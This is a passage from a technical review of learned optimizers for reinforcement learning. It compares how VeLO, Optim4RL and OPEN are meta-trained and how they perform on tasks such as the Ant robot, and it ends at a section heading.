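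The sequence of gradients in reinforcement learning may be unfamiliar to a learned optimizer even if each gradient resembles those it was trained on. TD targets drift, each new batch comes from a different policy, and gradient sizes may rise late in training, when a classifier's would have settled. An optimizer whose memory suits a steady problem will give too much weight to past gradients. Ordinary supervised gradients also shift during training, as the MNIST run shows, and continual learning involves abrupt changes of data and plasticity loss. Supervised tasks could therefore imitate some of these changes, although the standard meta-training tasks keep one data set for the whole run.

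The last change is that the same history of gradients can call for a different update. Suppose a weight in a classifier and a weight in a Deep Sea agent both produce the same long run of small gradients in one direction. Larger steps are probably best for the classifier, because they reach the minimum sooner, but they end the agent's exploration before it finds the reward. The agent would do better with small steps or some added randomness. An optimizer with only gradients as input would get at least one of the two updates wrong.

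This conflict has weaker counterparts in supervised training. Steps that reduce the training loss fastest may lead to a network that does worse on new examples, and short-horizon bias favours step sizes that are too small for a long run. In both cases, though, the data stay the same and longer training can make up for the optimizer's poor choice, whereas it does not help a Deep Sea agent that has settled on going left.

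## VeLO, a supervised learned optimizer tested on a simulated walking robot

Metz and colleagues built VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer, to train almost any network without tuning. When it appeared in 2022, it had by far the largest meta-training of any learned optimizer, and none of the meta-training tasks involved an agent or a reward. On their 83 main test tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. They also tested how far outside its meta-training distribution VeLO would still work by using it to train a simulated robot to walk, and it did much worse than Adam on that task.

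### How VeLO computes an update

In the 2022 tradeoffs study, one small network with fixed weights computed the update for every weight in every task. Such networks can do very well on a single task, but Metz and colleagues found that they lack the capacity for many different tasks. A larger network would take a lot of computation, because it runs once for every weight at every step. VeLO keeps this network tiny, with two hidden layers of four neurons each, and adds a larger network that changes the tiny one's weights throughout training.

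The larger network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that lasts from step to step, and it has 512 hidden units. It runs once per tensor, which means once for each weight matrix or bias vector of the network in training. One step goes as follows:

1. VeLO updates its running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and of the training loss over ten time scales.
2. For each tensor, the LSTM receives summary statistics of these gradient averages, the recent trend of the loss, and the fraction of training completed. Some information from the other tensors is mixed in.
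3. The LSTM outputs a number $c_{\text{lr}}$, which adjusts the step size for the whole tensor, and a set of mixing weights. The mixing weights combine a bank of ready-made tiny networks, which also come from meta-training, into one tiny network for this tensor.
4. This tiny network processes each weight of the tensor separately and outputs a direction $d$.

The paper gives the update to a tensor $p$ as

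$$\Delta p = 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, c_{\text{lr}}}\, \lVert p \rVert_2$$

The last factor is the overall size of the tensor's weights, so tensors with larger weights get larger steps. The tiny network also outputs a magnitude $m$, which the paper's text includes in the update but its formula omits.

Two of the inputs matter for reinforcement learning. VeLO encodes progress through training as nine values of the form

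$$\tanh\big(10\,(t/T - s)\big)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ the planned total, and $s$ a fixed fraction between 0.03 and 1.1. Each value changes smoothly from −1 to 1 as training passes the fraction $s$. The user therefore has to give VeLO the total number of steps in advance, and this is its only setting. VeLO uses these values to follow a step-size schedule that it learned in meta-training. On three small networks, its steps grew quickly at the start and shrank towards the end, and they differed between tensors by up to six orders of magnitude.

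The other input is the loss, which VeLO converts into values near −1 when it is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is rising. Metz and colleagues tested this input's effect by training an image classifier and giving VeLO the loss on held-out images instead of the training loss. Once the classifier began to overfit and the held-out loss stopped improving, VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting slowed. Meta-training had not rewarded this behavior, since it used only the training loss.

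VeLO reduces its steps when the loss input looks bad. If it did this when a PPO agent's value loss rose because the policy had improved, it would slow learning when there is something new to learn. We don't know whether this happened on the walking task, and the paper's account of that experiment does not specify which loss VeLO received.

### Meta-training without rewards

VeLO's meta-training tasks were image classification, image reconstruction and generation, language modelling, and the training of other small learned optimizers. A program generated them with random widths, depths, data sets and activation functions. It also altered many of them to make training less regular:

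- In 8% of tasks, ES estimated the gradients in place of backpropagation, using between one and sixteen pairs of perturbations.
- In 20% of tasks, the batches were smaller than usual, which makes gradients noisier.
- In 5% of tasks, each gradient arrived between one and eight steps late.
- In most tasks, a rescaling of the weights changed the size of the gradients, in extreme cases by a factor of a thousand.

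VeLO's training therefore included some noisy, outdated and badly scaled gradients, which also occur in reinforcement learning, but no data that depended on the network's own behaviour.

Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024) incorrectly write in *Narrowing the Focus* that VeLO's training problems ranged from linear regression to reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues state that they did not meta-train VeLO on any reinforcement learning tasks, and their list of task families includes none. The error matters because if VeLO had been trained on such tasks, a lack of reinforcement learning training could not explain its failure.

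VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the final training loss. This led to lower final losses than minimizing the average loss over the run would have, but it did not reward early progress, so the loss can stay flat or even rise for part of a run. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train two small image networks in runs of different lengths, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply near the end of every run.

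Improving late in training doesn't harm a classifier, but an agent whose policy stays poor for most of the run may have little useful experience to learn from by the time VeLO usually makes its final improvement. This could have hurt VeLO on the walking task, although nobody has tested whether it did.

Meta-training used between 1,000 and 4,000 TPUs for about four weeks. It applied ES to complete training runs, which lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 in the last phase. The researchers changed settings by hand during meta-training and had the resources for only one full-scale attempt. They call the procedure ad hoc and hard to replicate, so it is unclear how much of VeLO's behaviour a second attempt would reproduce.

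### The Ant test

The test used Ant, a standard task in the physics simulator Brax. Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints, and its reward roughly measures how far it moves to the right. Metz and colleagues trained it with two algorithms and compared VeLO with Adam under each:

- **PPO** trained a policy network with four layers of 32 neurons and a value network with five layers of 256.
- **ES** trained only the policy network. Here ES has a different job from the one it had in meta-training. It makes small random changes to the policy's weights, lets each altered policy control the robot, and estimates from the returns which changes are improvements.

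They repeated the runs with different values of $T$, the planned number of steps that VeLO receives as an input.

When trained using VeLO with PPO, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than it did using Adam at its default settings. With ES, the robot only stood in place, which Metz and colleagues describe as a local minimum that VeLO did not escape.

The Ant robot learned to walk when trained with Adam and the same algorithms, so the task is learnable, unlike the larger versions of Deep Sea, where the gradient points the wrong way. VeLO's failure on Ant must therefore involve its update rule, the tasks it was trained on, or how these interact with PPO and ES.

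VeLO did worst with ES, the version of the task with the least non-stationarity. ES has no value network, so it has no moving TD targets, and it keeps no old experience. Its objective, the average return of slightly altered policies, remains the same function of the weights throughout training. The remaining difficulties are noisy gradients and the local minimum at standing still. Steps that are too small, or that shrink when the loss stops falling, would be enough to keep the robot in that minimum.

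However, the ES result may have little to do with reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues also ran VeLO on a wider set of 109 tasks, which included ordinary tasks with ES gradients and the training of other learned optimizers. VeLO performed poorly on both. In the worst 5% or so of the wider set, its loss after 10,000 steps was no better than that of tuned Adam after about 300. If VeLO performs poorly with ES gradients even without an agent, it would probably do so on Ant too. Using ES gradients in 8% of its meta-training tasks was evidently not enough to prevent this.

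The PPO result is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning, but harder to interpret, because PPO combines moving targets, data from a changing policy and losses that do not measure the return. Practitioners also normally choose PPO's other settings, such as the number of passes over each batch, with Adam as the optimizer, which may put any replacement at a disadvantage. Ant is also only one task, though Moudgil and colleagues returned to VeLO in 2026 with agents that play Atari games.

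### Game data with a supervised loss

VeLO did well at training a Decision Transformer, a network that chooses actions like a reinforcement learning agent but is trained like a language model. From recordings of play, it learns to predict the next action in a sequence of images, actions and returns. To play, it is given a high return as the goal and outputs actions like those that led to high returns in the recordings. Metz and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer with 200 million weights on 46 Atari games at once. VeLO's training curve was about as good as that of Adam with a tuned step size and a custom schedule.

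| | Ant with PPO | Ant with ES | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | the current policy | slightly altered copies of the current policy | fixed recordings |
| Source of the gradient | advantages and TD targets | differences in return | errors in predicting recorded actions |
| Trained networks | small policy and value networks | small policy network | Transformer with 200 million weights |
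| Measure of success | reward | reward | training loss |
| VeLO against Adam | walks, but earns much less | stands still | about equal |

The comparison shows that VeLO can handle game data, including actions and rewards. This makes it more likely that the trouble on Ant came from learning by trial and error than from the subject matter. The result also fits the idea that VeLO works when the data and targets stay fixed.

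But the tests differ in several other ways. VeLO's meta-training included many small Transformers that predicted the next item in a sequence, so the Decision Transformer resembled those networks in form as well as in having a supervised loss. Ant requires continuous control of joints, while Atari players choose from a short list of buttons. The measures of success also differ, because Metz and colleagues compared training losses on the Atari data rather than game scores, and two networks with the same prediction error can differ in how well they play.

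A cleaner test, which the paper does not include, would keep the robot and its policy network and change only the source of the gradient. For example, VeLO could be used to train the same small network to imitate a recording of a robot that walks well. If VeLO succeeded at this but still fell short with PPO, neither the type of network nor the type of control could explain the shortfall.

### VeLO's other failures

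Metz and colleagues count VeLO as failing whenever it does not keep up with a tuned baseline, and they note that all its failures occurred on tasks very unlike those in meta-training. Their other examples help narrow down what went wrong on Ant.

VeLO fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with eight billion weights, its training run was unstable and did worse than Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. Only a few meta-training tasks had networks with as many as 25 million weights. Network size cannot explain the result on Ant, where the larger of the two networks has roughly 260,000 weights between its hidden layers.

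On a language model with 100 million weights, many VeLO runs diverged because the model's activations grew until they exceeded the numerical precision of the computation. VeLO's steps are proportional to the size of the weights, so such growth can reinforce itself. A very small penalty on large weights solved the problem, and VeLO then beat tuned Adafactor when the batches were small. A simple correction can therefore be enough even for a task far outside the meta-training distribution. Metz and colleagues do not report trying this penalty on Ant.

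VeLO was also weak on long runs. On a network that predicts crystal energies, it achieved more in 46,000 steps than the hand-tuned baseline did in 184,000. With runs of 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and its own results got worse. Run length could also matter on Ant, because PPO accumulates updates quickly, but changing the planned length did not bring VeLO up to Adam's level there.

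VeLO also has difficulty continuing a run beyond its planned end. The researchers took 620 tasks, split 20,000 steps of training into two parts at a random point, and compared four ways of starting the second part:

- Letting the step count run past the planned total gave the worst result in 52% of the tasks.
- Restarting VeLO from scratch on the partly trained network was the second worst option. It often made the loss jump, followed by a slow and incomplete recovery.
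- Keeping VeLO's memory but setting the step count back to zero was the best of the four in 25% of the tasks.
- Raising the planned total to cover both parts was the best of the four in 49%.

One uninterrupted run beat this last method in 54% of the tasks, which is close to half. Most of the loss in performance therefore seems to come from giving VeLO an inconsistent step count or erasing its memory.

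A related problem appears when VeLO takes over from another optimizer. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps, then switched to VeLO for 12,000 more. The loss jumped immediately. It later fell below what Adam would have reached by continuing, but stayed above the loss from a 12,000-step VeLO run that started from random weights. They attribute both problems to meta-training VeLO only on runs that began from random weights.

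PPO partly resembles this situation because the network starts each new batch of experience with already trained weights. If VeLO works poorly with such weights, it might damage the policy after every batch, and the damaged policy would then collect the next one. But the resemblance is limited because, on Ant, VeLO began with random weights and could keep its memory and a consistent step count throughout, the conditions under which it worked best.

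No ablation isolated the cause of VeLO's result on Ant. Metz and colleagues did not change VeLO's inputs there, and they did not meta-train a comparable optimizer on reinforcement learning tasks or with a different meta-objective. Changing the inputs would be easy to try because VeLO's weights are public. The negative return could replace the loss input, as the held-out loss did in another of their experiments, without new meta-training.

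### The case for broader meta-training

Metz and colleagues expect that a broader meta-training distribution would help with tasks such as reinforcement learning. They say this only briefly, but several of their results support it.

The best evidence for this remedy is that it has already worked once. After the first three phases of meta-training, in which runs had at most 20,000 steps, VeLO did poorly on longer runs. The researchers then raised the limit to 200,000 steps, and its results on long runs improved dramatically. Filling this gap in the meta-training distribution largely removed the failure it had caused, with no change to the update rule or its inputs.

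VeLO also transferred to many kinds of supervised task that were not in its meta-training. It matched or beat its baselines on speech recognition, translation, object detection and the reconstruction of 3D scenes from photographs. If small image and language tasks were enough for this transfer, meta-training on a moderate number of small reinforcement learning tasks might let VeLO train a similarly wide range of agents.

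Adding such tasks would not necessarily worsen VeLO's performance on other tasks, because the LSTM can give each task its own version of the tiny network. When the researchers recorded the LSTM's outputs on about a hundred small tasks, similar tasks had similar outputs, which suggests that VeLO already uses somewhat different rules for different kinds of task. Even if an agent and a classifier had the same gradients, their losses might differ, and VeLO could learn to use that difference.

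Meta-training would also need little change, since ES could use the final return in place of the final loss. Starting from the existing VeLO might keep the required compute modest. In one experiment, five days of further meta-training on 16 accelerators raised VeLO's speed on a small language model from 3.2 to 4.2 times Adam's. The gain partly carried over to a model four times as wide.

VeLO also provides the main evidence against the remedy. Its meta-training distribution included both ES gradients and the training of learned optimizers, yet it still struggled with both. When the researchers used VeLO to meta-train a new optimizer with the same design, the run quickly diverged. Including a kind of task in meta-training is therefore not always enough. These tasks may have been too rare or too different from the full-size versions, or the update rule may be unable to handle them. Metz and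 colleagues admit that they chose the mix of tasks largely by rule of thumb and that it probably has too much variety in some areas and too little in others.

Other researchers emphasized the optimizer's design more. Lan and colleagues concluded from VeLO's failure that designing learned optimizers for reinforcement learning was still hard, and Goldie and colleagues later objected that broader training would not be enough.

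### Doubts about the supervised results

The case for broader meta-training assumes that VeLO's transfer among supervised tasks was as good as its makers reported. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, disputed this after an independent test. They used four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. After the same number of steps, the losses were as follows:

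| Task | Training loss, best hand-designed | Training loss, VeLO | Validation loss, best hand-designed | Validation loss, VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
| FastMRI | 0.2692 | 0.2804 | 0.2850 | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 1.6345 | 1.5017 |
| OGBG | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0462 | 0.0522 |

VeLO was meta-trained to achieve low training loss, but it had the lowest training loss on only one of the four tasks. The comparison somewhat favours hand-designed optimizers because the "best hand-designed" optimizer varies by column, but Adam alone also had a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four tasks.

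Rezk and colleagues also measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while VeLO reached only the one for OGBG, and more slowly than Adam. On validation targets, which use data held out from training, VeLO reached three of the four and Adam reached one. The researchers suggest that VeLO did better on validation partly because it fit the training data less closely, which can reduce overfitting.

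They also object to the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the planned number of steps acts as a setting. When they gave VeLO 75% of the steps that would fit into the time limit, it reached the training target on Criteo but missed the one on OGBG. With 100%, the results were reversed. The user would have to find the better value by trial, as with Adam's step size. On Ant, Metz and colleagues also tried several planned step counts, and VeLO still did worse than Adam with its default settings.

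Rezk and colleagues attribute part of VeLO's weakness to poor generalization, because the tasks they tested are less like its meta-training tasks than most of the 83 in the original evaluation. If so, the failure on Ant is an extreme case of a problem VeLO already has with supervised tasks, and part of it might have occurred on any unfamiliar task.

The two evaluations also disagree on shared tasks. On ImageNet, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched the best of 20 Adam runs in training loss but did substantially worse on validation data, while Rezk and colleagues found that its training loss was poor but its validation loss was the best. On OGBG, VeLO's training loss was about average among the Adam runs in the original evaluation and the best of all in the later one. Differences in the baselines, their tuning and the training budgets were evidently enough to reverse the rankings. The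 size of the gap on Ant under PPO, measured on one robot against one baseline, may depend just as much on the setup. Setup differences less easily explain why the robot never started to walk under ES.

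## Optim4RL, an optimizer shaped like Adam and trained on reinforcement learning

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning tasks, so its poor result on Ant leaves open whether adding them would have been enough to fix this. Lan and colleagues meta-trained a learned optimizer, Optim4RL, and three other designs entirely on reinforcement learning. They first described Optim4RL in February 2023 and published it in 2024. It learned to train agents on all four of their main tasks. The other designs often failed, even though each was meta-trained on the same task it was tested on.

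### The update rule

Optim4RL applies one small rule to every weight separately, and the only outside input is the gradient. Where Adam computes two running averages, Optim4RL has two small recurrent networks. The first receives the gradient $g_t$ and outputs a number $o_1$. The second receives $g_t^2$ and outputs $o_2$. The update is then

$$m_t = \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\, e^{o_1}, \qquad v_t = e^{o_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t + \epsilon}}$$

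with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a step size $\alpha$ that the user chooses. Each recurrent network keeps a memory of eight numbers per weight and feeds into two layers of 16 neurons. In principle the memories can hold running averages like Adam's, so Lan and colleagues left out the hand-made averages that most learned optimizers receive as inputs.

Neural networks are poor at approximating division and square roots, so a network that had to produce the whole update would use much of its capacity to imitate these operations. In Optim4RL, the formula performs them, and the networks supply only the numerator and the denominator. Lan and colleagues wanted a form that includes good optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp but excludes most bad ones.

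The exponentials matter at least as much as the fraction. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the update simplifies to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\, e^{\,o_1 - o_2/2}$$

Dividing one exponential by another only subtracts their exponents, so the two networks together set a single positive number, the length of the step. The current gradient alone sets the step's direction. Moderate outputs cover a huge range of lengths. For example, lowering $o_1$ from 0 to −18 makes the step about 66 million times shorter.

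Optim4RL takes the direction of each update from the sign of the current gradient, so it can never move a weight uphill on the current batch. This also means it cannot reproduce Adam, which follows an average of past gradients. Suppose a weight has had a gradient of 1 for many steps and then gets one of −0.1. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam's average falls from 1 to 0.89, so Adam keeps moving the weight in the same direction. Optim4RL has to reverse direction and can at most make the step small. It can reproduce basic RMSProp, which does not average the gradient itself. If the sign of zero counts as zero, Optim4RL also leaves a weight in place when its gradient is exactly zero, so it cannot revive a dormant neuron.

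An earlier version of the paper gives another argument for building structure into the update rule. Lan and colleagues collected all the gradients from training an agent in a gridworld and trained a recurrent network to copy them, as a learned optimizer would have to do to imitate SGD with a step size of 1. After 1,000 passes over the data, only about 75% of the copies were within 10% of the original gradient, although the same network soon learned to copy uniformly distributed random numbers without error.

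The test is somewhat unfair because the network was trained to reduce squared error. For a gradient of 0.001, even an output of zero gives a squared error of only one millionth, so training barely corrects such mistakes. The difficulty comes from inputs that range over many orders of magnitude, as gradients in supervised learning also do. The published version omits this experiment and a step that split each gradient into its sign and its logarithm before passing it to the networks.

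### Meta-training with staggered agents

Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL with backpropagation instead of ES. One round has three steps:

1. The agent collects a batch of experience and Optim4RL updates its weights. This happens four times.
2. The agent collects a fifth batch, on which the program computes a loss.
3. Backpropagation across the four updates gives the meta-gradient, and Adam uses it to change Optim4RL's own parameters.

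Backpropagation treats the gradients that enter Optim4RL as constants. For SGD with a learned step size $\theta$, the same shortcut removes the matrix products from the derivative given in the first section and leaves

$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\theta} \approx -\Big\langle g_T,\; \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} g_i \Big\rangle$$

The step size grows if the gradient after the last update still points in roughly the same direction as the earlier ones, because longer steps would then have lowered the loss further. Without the matrix products, the meta-gradient is much less likely to explode, but it doesn't include the effect of each update on later gradients.

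Four updates are very few compared with the roughly 312,000 in one PPO run in the setup that Goldie and colleagues later used for Ant. Lan and colleagues chose four because longer stretches need more memory and computation, although Wu and colleagues had found severe short-horizon bias even in runs of 100 updates. The optimizer is also scored on a loss rather than the return, and Lan and colleagues warn that a lower loss on the fifth batch need not mean a better policy.

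A short stretch also covers only one stage of training. Since an agent's gradients change a great deal during a run, meta-training on one agent would fit Optim4RL first to early gradients and then to late ones. Lan and colleagues' remedy, pipeline training, runs many agents in parallel, each with its own task and its own optimizer memory. Every agent starts again from new weights after a fixed number of iterations, and the restarts are staggered. With three agents and a restart every three iterations, the number of iterations since each agent's last restart is as follows:

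| Iteration | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every iteration includes one agent at the start of its training, one in the middle and one at the end. The real experiments used between 64 and 2,048 agents. To measure the effect, Lan and colleagues also meta-trained Optim4RL without pipeline training and compared the returns of the agents it trained:

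| Task | With pipeline training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Small gridworld | 32.22 ± 0.52 | 30.64 ± 0.69 |
| Large gridworld | 23.10 ± 0.31 | 22.47 ± 0.51 |
| Ant | 6421 ± 355 | 5038 ± 235 |
| Humanoid | 8440 ± 364 | 6557 ± 1055 |

Humanoid is a two-legged robot in Brax, the simulator that also contains Ant. The gain is 3% to 5% in the gridworlds and nearly 30% for the two robots, where the 90% confidence intervals are far apart. The intervals cover ten runs and probably do not include the variation between repeated meta-training runs, which can be large for learned optimizers. If the gain is real, it came without new tasks, new inputs or a different update rule. ELO later improved supervised learned optimizers in a related way, by including more of the late stages of a run in meta-training.

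### Other optimizers with the same meta-training

The comparison that bears most directly on missing tasks involves three other learned optimizers. Lan and colleagues meta-trained each of them on a single task, with pipeline training, and then tested it on that same task. The three were:

- **L2LGD²**, a 2016 design by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, in which a recurrent network outputs the update directly.
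- **STAR**, a 2022 design by James Harrison and colleagues, which adds terms from hand-designed optimizers such as Adam to the output of a network, to make training more stable.
- **LinearOptim**, a variant of Optim4RL made for this comparison. Its update is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,(a\, g_t + b)$, where a recurrent network outputs $a$ and $b$.

The tasks were Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, the large gridworld, Ant and Humanoid.

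| Optimizer | Catch | Large gridworld | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2LGD² | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| LinearOptim | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| STAR | faster than Adam | learns poorly | similar to Adam | unstable, collapses at the end |
| Optim4RL | faster than Adam | learns | similar to Adam | learns |

Each of these optimizers was meta-trained only on the task it was tested on, yet two of the three designs failed on all four tasks. A lack of reinforcement learning tasks in meta-training therefore cannot fully explain why learned optimizers fail at reinforcement learning. VeLO might have done better on Ant if its meta-training had included such tasks, but they would probably have helped a design like L2LGD² very little.

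The failed designs can probably still express a good rule. LinearOptim becomes RMSProp if $b$ is zero and $a$ is one divided by the square root of a running average of $g^2$, and its recurrent network could learn to keep such an average. Meta-training failed to find good settings, so the form of the rule seems to matter mainly because it makes them easier to find.

The starting point may explain much of this. When the outputs of Optim4RL's networks are near zero, every weight moves by about $\alpha$ against its gradient, which is already a usable optimizer. When LinearOptim's outputs are near zero, the weights hardly move at all. If $a$ is negative, it moves the weights along the gradient instead of against it, and $b$ moves them in directions unrelated to the gradient. Either could set off the vicious spiral that Lan and colleagues describe. Optim4RL would avoid the worst of it because its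 updates have the correct sign from the beginning.

Some of Optim4RL's success may therefore be built in rather than learned. Training the agents with the fixed rule $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$ would be a simple control, but the paper does not include it. LinearOptim also has one recurrent network instead of Optim4RL's two, so the formula is not the only difference between them.

Numerical instability was a separate problem, mainly for STAR. Over 80% of the meta-training settings that the researchers tried for it in Humanoid, and over 50% in Ant, ended in invalid numbers. This seldom happened with L2LGD², LinearOptim or Optim4RL. Stability was evidently not enough for learning, though, because L2LGD² and LinearOptim still produced poor agents.

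### From gridworlds to robots

A useful optimizer has to work on tasks outside its meta-training distribution. In the earlier version of the paper, Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL on the large gridworld alone and tried it on four Brax tasks. It worked on Humanoid and on a robot arm called ur5e, but failed on Ant and on Grasp, a task with a robot hand. When they plotted the gradient sizes for each task, those from Humanoid and ur5e largely overlapped with those from the gridworld, but those from Ant and Grasp did not.

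Optim4RL is sensitive to the size of gradients even though its update resembles Adam's. Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which cancels their scale. In Optim4RL, the second network outputs $v_t$, and nothing guarantees that $v_t$ grows with the gradients. Optim4RL has to learn this relationship from examples, and one gridworld provides only a narrow range of gradient sizes.

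Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL on six gridworlds that differed in size, episode length (50 or 500 steps) and how quickly objects reappeared. They also multiplied the rewards by a different factor in each gridworld, from 1 to 1,000, because larger rewards lead to larger gradients. The gridworld agents learned with A2C and chose among nine discrete moves. They then tested Optim4RL on simulated robots that learned with PPO, used different networks and took continuous actions.

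On the eight Brax tasks reported in the earlier version, Optim4RL did better than Adam and RMSProp on one (Fetch), equally well on four (ur5e, Ant, Grasp and HalfCheetah) and slightly worse on three (Humanoid, Pusher and Reacher). Ant and Grasp, the two earlier failures, were now successes. This is good evidence that gaps in the meta-training distribution cause failures even when the form of the rule is adequate. It isn't conclusive, because going from one gridworld to six changed the reward patterns and episode lengths as well as the gradient sizes.

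The published version shows results on Ant, Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker2D. Lan and colleagues describe Optim4RL as competitive with Adam and RMSProp on these four tasks and far better than VeLO on Ant. Its meta-training took a few GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what VeLO's took.

The comparison with VeLO is rough because Lan and colleagues did not run VeLO themselves but estimated its performance from a curve in Metz and colleagues' paper. The two papers may differ in details of the agent or the simulator. The agents did differ in the earlier experiment, where Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL on Ant. To save memory, they used 64 neurons per layer in the value network, while Metz and colleagues used 256. VeLO's poor result relative to Adam is more reliable, since the VeLO and Adam results came from the same setup.

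The choice of what to report may also make Optim4RL look better than it is. In the earlier version, the researchers saved Optim4RL at several stages of meta-training, tested each saved copy on the eight Brax tasks and reported the best one, so the test tasks helped select the optimizer. Six small gridworlds and two related algorithms are also a narrow basis for the general-purpose optimizer they hoped to build. For example, neither A2C nor PPO reuses a large store of old experience.

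Optim4RL does tolerate some changes in the agent's settings. After meta-training with default values, it worked in two gridworlds across different discount factors, weights on random behaviour and ways of estimating advantages. Most returns in the large gridworld were between about 20 and 25, and the lowest was 18, at a discount factor of 0.9. Without the same test for Adam, however, it is hard to know whether these results are due to the optimizer or to easy gridworlds.

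None of these papers reports meta-training Optim4RL on supervised tasks with a similarly wide range of gradient sizes and then testing it on robots, which would help to separate the possible causes. If that worked, the form of the rule and the range of gradients would explain the transfer, and meta-training on agents would be unnecessary. VeLO's meta-training already included widely rescaled gradients, so a wide range was not enough for VeLO's form of update.

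### The 2024 retest

Goldie and colleagues included Optim4RL among the baselines for OPEN, their learned optimizer. They meta-trained it separately on Ant and on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Freeway and Space Invaders. Optim4RL did not consistently beat the hand-designed optimizers. Goldie and colleagues interpreted the original results the same way, and Lan and colleagues had claimed only that Optim4RL was competitive. This is disappointing for someone choosing an optimizer, given the compute that meta-training requires. It is less discouraging for the question of transfer, because Optim4RL did not fall well short of Adam on Ant, whereas VeLO did.

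In their retest, Goldie and colleagues kept the two recurrent networks but meta-trained them with ES, scoring each optimizer by the agent's final return after a complete training run. This removed two weaknesses of the original meta-training, its horizon of four updates and its use of a loss as the score. If these had been the main limits on Optim4RL's performance, it should have improved markedly.

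In some environments, meta-training made no progress, and the final optimizer performed almost exactly like the untrained one. In Space Invaders, the best version came from generation 24 of roughly 400 (a generation is one ES update). These results support the suspicion that much of Optim4RL's ability comes from its Adam-like form. They may also mean that ES was badly set up for this optimizer, since all the learned optimizers in the study shared the same untuned ES settings. Each optimizer also had only one meta-training run per environment.

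The step size may also have held Optim4RL back. Goldie and colleagues found that tuning it took too much compute, so they fixed it at a tenth of Adam's tuned value in each environment. They reasoned that Optim4RL begins close to a rule that uses only the sign of Adam's update, and such rules generally need smaller steps than Adam. They also point out that the networks can compensate for a poor choice. For example, increasing $o_1 - o_2/2$ by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ multiplies every step by ten. But ES has to find this change, and it evidently did not where meta-training made no progress. The hand-designed optimizers did have their step sizes tuned in each environment.

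Optim4RL did better when Goldie and colleagues meta-trained a larger version on all four games at once, though its combined score stayed below Adam's. They suggest the additional training samples may have helped. A broader set of tasks can therefore help even on games already in the meta-training distribution, perhaps because the signal from a single game is too noisy to improve on the starting rule.

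## OPEN, an optimizer given information about the difficulties of reinforcement learning

Goldie and colleagues introduced OPEN (learned optimization for plasticity, exploration and non-stationarity) in the same 2024 paper in which they retested Optim4RL. OPEN's update rule is much freer than Optim4RL's, which is narrow, close to Adam's, and takes only the gradient as input. OPEN also takes inputs that describe how the agent's training is going.

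OPEN's design follows from a disagreement about VeLO. Metz and colleagues expected broader meta-training to help with tasks such as reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues believe that learned optimizers that cannot target reinforcement learning's specific difficulties would underperform even if such tasks were in their meta-training distribution. "Underperform" could mean doing worse than an optimizer with suitable inputs, or worse than Adam. The second meaning is harder to defend, because Adam uses only gradients and still trains agents well.

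### Nineteen inputs for every weight

OPEN receives 19 numbers for each of the agent's weights. Fifteen are common in supervised learned optimizers and encode the weight's value, its gradient, and six running averages of the gradient over different time scales. OPEN receives the gradient and each average as a sign and a logarithm, which makes very small values easier to distinguish. It also rescales these inputs to a standard size within each tensor. This removes most of the sensitivity to gradient size that made Optim4RL fail on Ant after meta-training on a single gridworld.

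The other four inputs, and a source of random noise in the update, each address a known difficulty. Most of them adapt a remedy that other researchers had designed by hand:

| Part of OPEN | Difficulty | Related earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the current batch | non-stationarity | step-size schedules and Adam's correction of its early averages |
| Progress through all of training | non-stationarity | learned reinforcement learning algorithms that receive the time |
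| Position of the weight's layer in the network | plasticity loss | resetting only the layers near the output |
| Dormancy score of the neuron the weight leads into | plasticity loss | resetting dormant neurons |
| Learned noise in the policy's updates | exploration and plasticity loss | adding noise to a policy's weights |

OPEN receives two measures of progress because PPO's data change abruptly with each new batch. In the MinAtar games, an agent collects about 1,220 batches of experience and makes 32 updates on each, in four passes of eight updates. The first input in the table is 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 during the four passes, then returns to zero for the next batch. The second stays constant within a batch and rises by 1/1,220 from one batch to the next. OPEN could therefore learn to rely less on its gradient averages just after a new batch arrives, or to take smaller steps near the end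 of training.

When a weight's gradient is zero, the dormancy score lets OPEN move the weight if it leads into a dead neuron and leave it alone if it has reached its best value.

VeLO already took progress through training as an input, and its LSTM could respond to differences between tensors. It had no input for progress through the current batch and no direct measure of dormancy. OPEN's inputs therefore differ less from those of a large supervised optimizer than the table might suggest.

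### A free update with learned noise

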